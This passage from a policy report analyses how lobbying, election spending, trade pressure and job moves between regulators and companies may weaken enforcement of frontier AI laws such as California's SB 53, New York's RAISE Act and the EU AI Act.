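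In the model, leaving the most determined offender alone makes sense only because the size of the punishment is fixed and its only purpose is deterrence. A real regulator might instead ask legislators for a larger penalty or ask a judge to order the offender to stop. But the result is still relevant to SB 53, whose maximum penalty of $1 million may be too low to deter the largest developers from a profitable violation.

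Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel then examined 173 large US bank holding companies and the banks they owned. Lobbying was associated with fewer enforcement actions at companies with strong corporate governance, but with more at poorly governed ones. If regulators were simply returning favours, poorly governed companies should have benefited too. The researchers claim only that their data can't rule out the information explanation, and they consider their study complementary to Lambert's.

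### What the correlations can't establish

Political spending may not cause lenient treatment, even if the two are strongly correlated. Based on Gordon and Hafer's model, causation could run the other way. If companies cut their political spending when their problems become public, the companies that spend little will include many that regulators already have good reason to inspect. Companies that spend more would then seem to get lenient treatment even if their money had no effect. In Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel's study of banks, however, companies with poorly performing subsidiaries were more likely to lobby.

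Large banks also lobby more, and regulators may treat them differently for other reasons, such as fear of causing a panic. In an earlier version of his study covering 1999 to 2012, Lambert (2015) tried to isolate the effect of lobbying by using two characteristics that should affect how much a bank lobbies but not how regulators treat it: its headquarters' distance from Washington and the number of offices it had at the start. The method fails if either is connected to enforcement in some other way. The number of offices might be, because it partly measures size, but Lambert also controlled for current size and repeated the analysis without large banks.

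The two industries provide reasonable evidence that politically active companies can get lighter enforcement than others. It is uncertain how much of the difference comes from pressure. Nobody could run a similar study of frontier AI yet, because there are only about ten companies and regulators have brought hardly any cases.

### How California weakened SB 53

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns", including a narrower definition of a reportable incident and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections. The table shows other changes that affect enforcement.

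| Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Maximum civil penalty of $10 million | Maximum of $1 million per violation |
| Heavier duties above $100 million in annual revenue | Heavier duties above $500 million |
| Attorney general can change which developers the law covers | Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature |
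| Companies publish risk assessments of models they use internally | Companies send the state confidential summaries |

The bill was already much milder than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly, SB 1047 would have set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

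Opponents of the bill included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies. Three other business groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The committee doesn't record who asked for which change, and some of the changes don't match what these groups wanted. For example, the three groups complained that the bill focused on large developers and ignored smaller ones with equally dangerous models, but legislators raised the revenue threshold.

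Industry opposition and the risk of another veto are more likely reasons for legislators dropping the audits than expert advice. Newsom had asked a group of experts to recommend a policy after his veto, and the committee notes that the audits matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that, without audits, catching a company that broke its own safety promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

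The lower penalty probably matters less for the largest developers. In the earlier example, a company with $10 billion in turnover gains $38 million by skipping a week-long test. To fine the company more than it gained, California would have needed to count four violations under the old maximum, compared with 39 now. A $10 million penalty would have been a much bigger threat to a developer with $600 million in revenue.

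Unlike the trade groups, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, made the request in an August 2025 letter. Transformer argues that this would have let companies avoid state rules by meeting looser ones. The final act contains a narrower provision, which allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict. There is no evidence that Lehane's letter led to this provision.

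### New York's lower penalties

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul then negotiated these limits down to $1 million and $3 million, so the maximum for a first violation now matches California's.

Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the original bill. But Hochul could also argue that developers should face similar rules in both states, and President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws shortly before she approved the act. Even if she had agreed with none of the industry's complaints, she might have preferred a law that was harder to attack as an outlier.

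### Lobbying for the EU's delay

On 3 July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking the European Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause the next day. In November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

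The companies got only part of what they had asked for in the letter. Legislators delayed the high-risk rules by less than two years and did not pause the duties on general-purpose models.

The sequence of events suggests that lobbying helped, but the companies weren't the only ones asking for a pause. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for one in June, and in September the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi proposed one for high-risk systems. The technical standards were also late, which gave officials a reason to change their minds even without pressure. Lobbying may have had more effect on the decision to postpone the duties rather than only the fines, because the companies had asked for a pause in the duties.

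### Money for elections

Companies and their owners can also spend money on elections to try to influence who writes the next amendment or budget. In August 2025, Meta set up a super PAC for California politics, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed another called Leading the Future. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. According to Transformer, both super PACs aim to discourage AI regulation.

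Leading the Future began with more than $100 million. In November 2025, before Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, it announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the act and was running for Congress. Other legislators could see from the announcement that sponsoring an AI safety law could bring a well-funded campaign against them, though nobody can count how many bills this deterred.

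In February 2026 Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The same month the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections, starting in Texas and Illinois. Illinois later enacted the only one of the three state frontier laws that requires yearly audits, so heavy election spending doesn't guarantee that a state's legislators will oppose regulation.

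Spending on this scale could affect enforcement even if no candidate promises anything in return. An attorney general considering a case against a developer would know that the developer's owners could finance an opponent at the next election. This resembles Gordon and Hafer's theory about nuclear inspectors. Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that such a threat doesn't always deter a lawsuit.

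### Pressure from Washington

The European Commission faces pressure from the US government as well as from companies. In early September 2025 it postponed a planned fine on Google over its advertising technology, reportedly because the EU's trade commissioner feared that the fine would upset tariff negotiations with the United States. A few days later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, and President Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation.

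In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies and named several, including Mistral AI. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States. Soares treats Trump's threat over the July 2026 Google fine as part of the same dispute. The threat came shortly before the AI Office gained the power to fine model providers.

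Tariff pressure from Washington differs from ordinary regulatory capture, because European officials who give in to it gain nothing from American companies. They might give in to protect European exporters from tariffs. The commissioners who approve a fine on an AI developer also have to consider what the fine would cost European carmakers. American developers benefit whatever the officials' motive, and they can ask Washington for help that a European company such as Mistral can't get.

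So far the Commission has continued to fine American companies. Threats could still lead it to open fewer cases or choose smaller fines, and outsiders would have trouble detecting either. A small fine, for example, may reflect a minor breach, legal caution or worry about trade negotiations.

### Anthropic's support for SB 53

Industry doesn't always push for weaker enforcement. After the Hugging Face attack, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, criticised Europe's "silence", according to Soares. In California, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 while other technology companies and trade groups lobbied against it.

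Anthropic told legislators that the act would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. It warned that, without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

This argument is coherent, because a company that spends money on safety is at a disadvantage if its competitors can skip the work, so it may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. The argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, since the law would cost Anthropic little and might impose higher costs on less careful competitors.

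Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after legislators amended it and after they had removed the audits. The company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Its support is therefore weak evidence that it would have accepted stricter enforcement.

Other companies feared the act would lead to something worse. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, a Californian environmental law from 1970, seemed simple when it passed but led to long legal battles over new buildings. The comparison is imperfect because private opponents of a project bring much of the litigation under CEQA, whereas only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties.

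### OpenAI's change of position

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during development and stronger cybersecurity throughout the process. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes this as a reversal, because the company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier.

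Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* treats OpenAI's request for new requirements in SB 53 as a change of emphasis. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom did not mention the bill by name, and during 2026 the company had begun to support compatible state laws as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". But the letter asked for exemptions from state requirements while SB 53 was before the legislature. Asking to add requirements to the same law a year later is a substantial change, even if OpenAI never formally opposed the bill.

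OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". It had recently learned how serious the danger was, which could plausibly explain its change of mind. It was also already working on better safeguards, which it said had taken substantial engineering work and computing power and had delayed its research. A legal requirement would place similar burdens on its competitors.

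Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. Smaller companies would have to spend more on staff, technology and internal reviews. OpenAI itself had warned in its 2025 letter that large companies could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura added that the new protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI.

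The moat argument is close to Stigler's theory, but its strength depends on who would have to comply. If California added the monitoring duty only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, start-ups would be exempt, and the duty would mostly affect rivals such as Google and Anthropic, which can afford it. The law would protect OpenAI from new competitors only if legislators extended the duty to smaller developers.

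OpenAI also had a legal and political reason to make the proposal, since it was trying to reassure regulators and investors after the attack and could expect officials to investigate it. Press accounts of the proposal don't mention higher penalties, outside audits or a wider duty to report incidents, all of which would have given the state more power over OpenAI. The governor's office has since recommended wider incident reporting and independent testing. OpenAI's response to a bill with these measures would be better evidence of its position than its request for monitoring.

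### Moving between regulators and companies

People who work on AI policy often move between government, research institutes and the companies that governments regulate. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues gives an unusually clear picture of this because it lists where its writers and advisers worked during the project and where they work now. Six of the 18 people named had changed jobs.

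One moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. Two moved to AI developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI. Two joined Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds AI safety work, and one joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was one of three leaders of the expert group whose recommendations became the basis for SB 53. Ball advised the White House on AI and was a prominent critic of SB 1047. Their moves show that the field is so small that someone who advises a state on how to supervise developers may soon work for one. Neither move is evidence of wrongdoing, and 18 people on one report are not a representative sample.

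Regulators gain expertise when they hire people from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A former developer knows which internal records exist, how testers can make a model look safer than it is, and which excuses are implausible. A regulator that refused to hire such people would have to rely more on what companies chose to explain.

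The main risk comes when officials expect to work for a developer later. They might avoid offending a future employer even if no one asks them to. Or they might be stricter, because a reputation for finding problems could make them more valuable to a company that wants to avoid those problems. A departing official also knows which tests the regulator can't run and which cases it considers weak.

Research on banks is mixed. Lambert (2015) found that lobbyists who had held public jobs were better at reducing the probability of enforcement. He also cites Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who found no evidence that the prospect of a job in banking made state regulators more lenient than federal ones. Shive and Forster found that financial companies that hired from a regulator were more likely to face action from it. This may be because companies hire former regulators when they expect trouble.

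The problem is harder in AI because an official who could earn several times as much at a developer has a strong reason to keep that option open. Governments commonly respond with a waiting period. California, for example, bars many officials from accepting payment to lobby their former agency for a year after they leave. EU officials must declare any new job they take within two years of leaving, and their institution can forbid a job that creates a conflict of interest.

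A stricter rule could make recruitment worse. If the AI Office barred its technical staff from joining any frontier developer for two years, they could not work for most of the private employers that want their skills during that time, and many candidates would never apply. Keeping officials off cases that involve a former employer, or one they are negotiating a job with, would do less harm. Regulators could also publish where their staff came from and where they went, as the Carnegie report does for its contributors.
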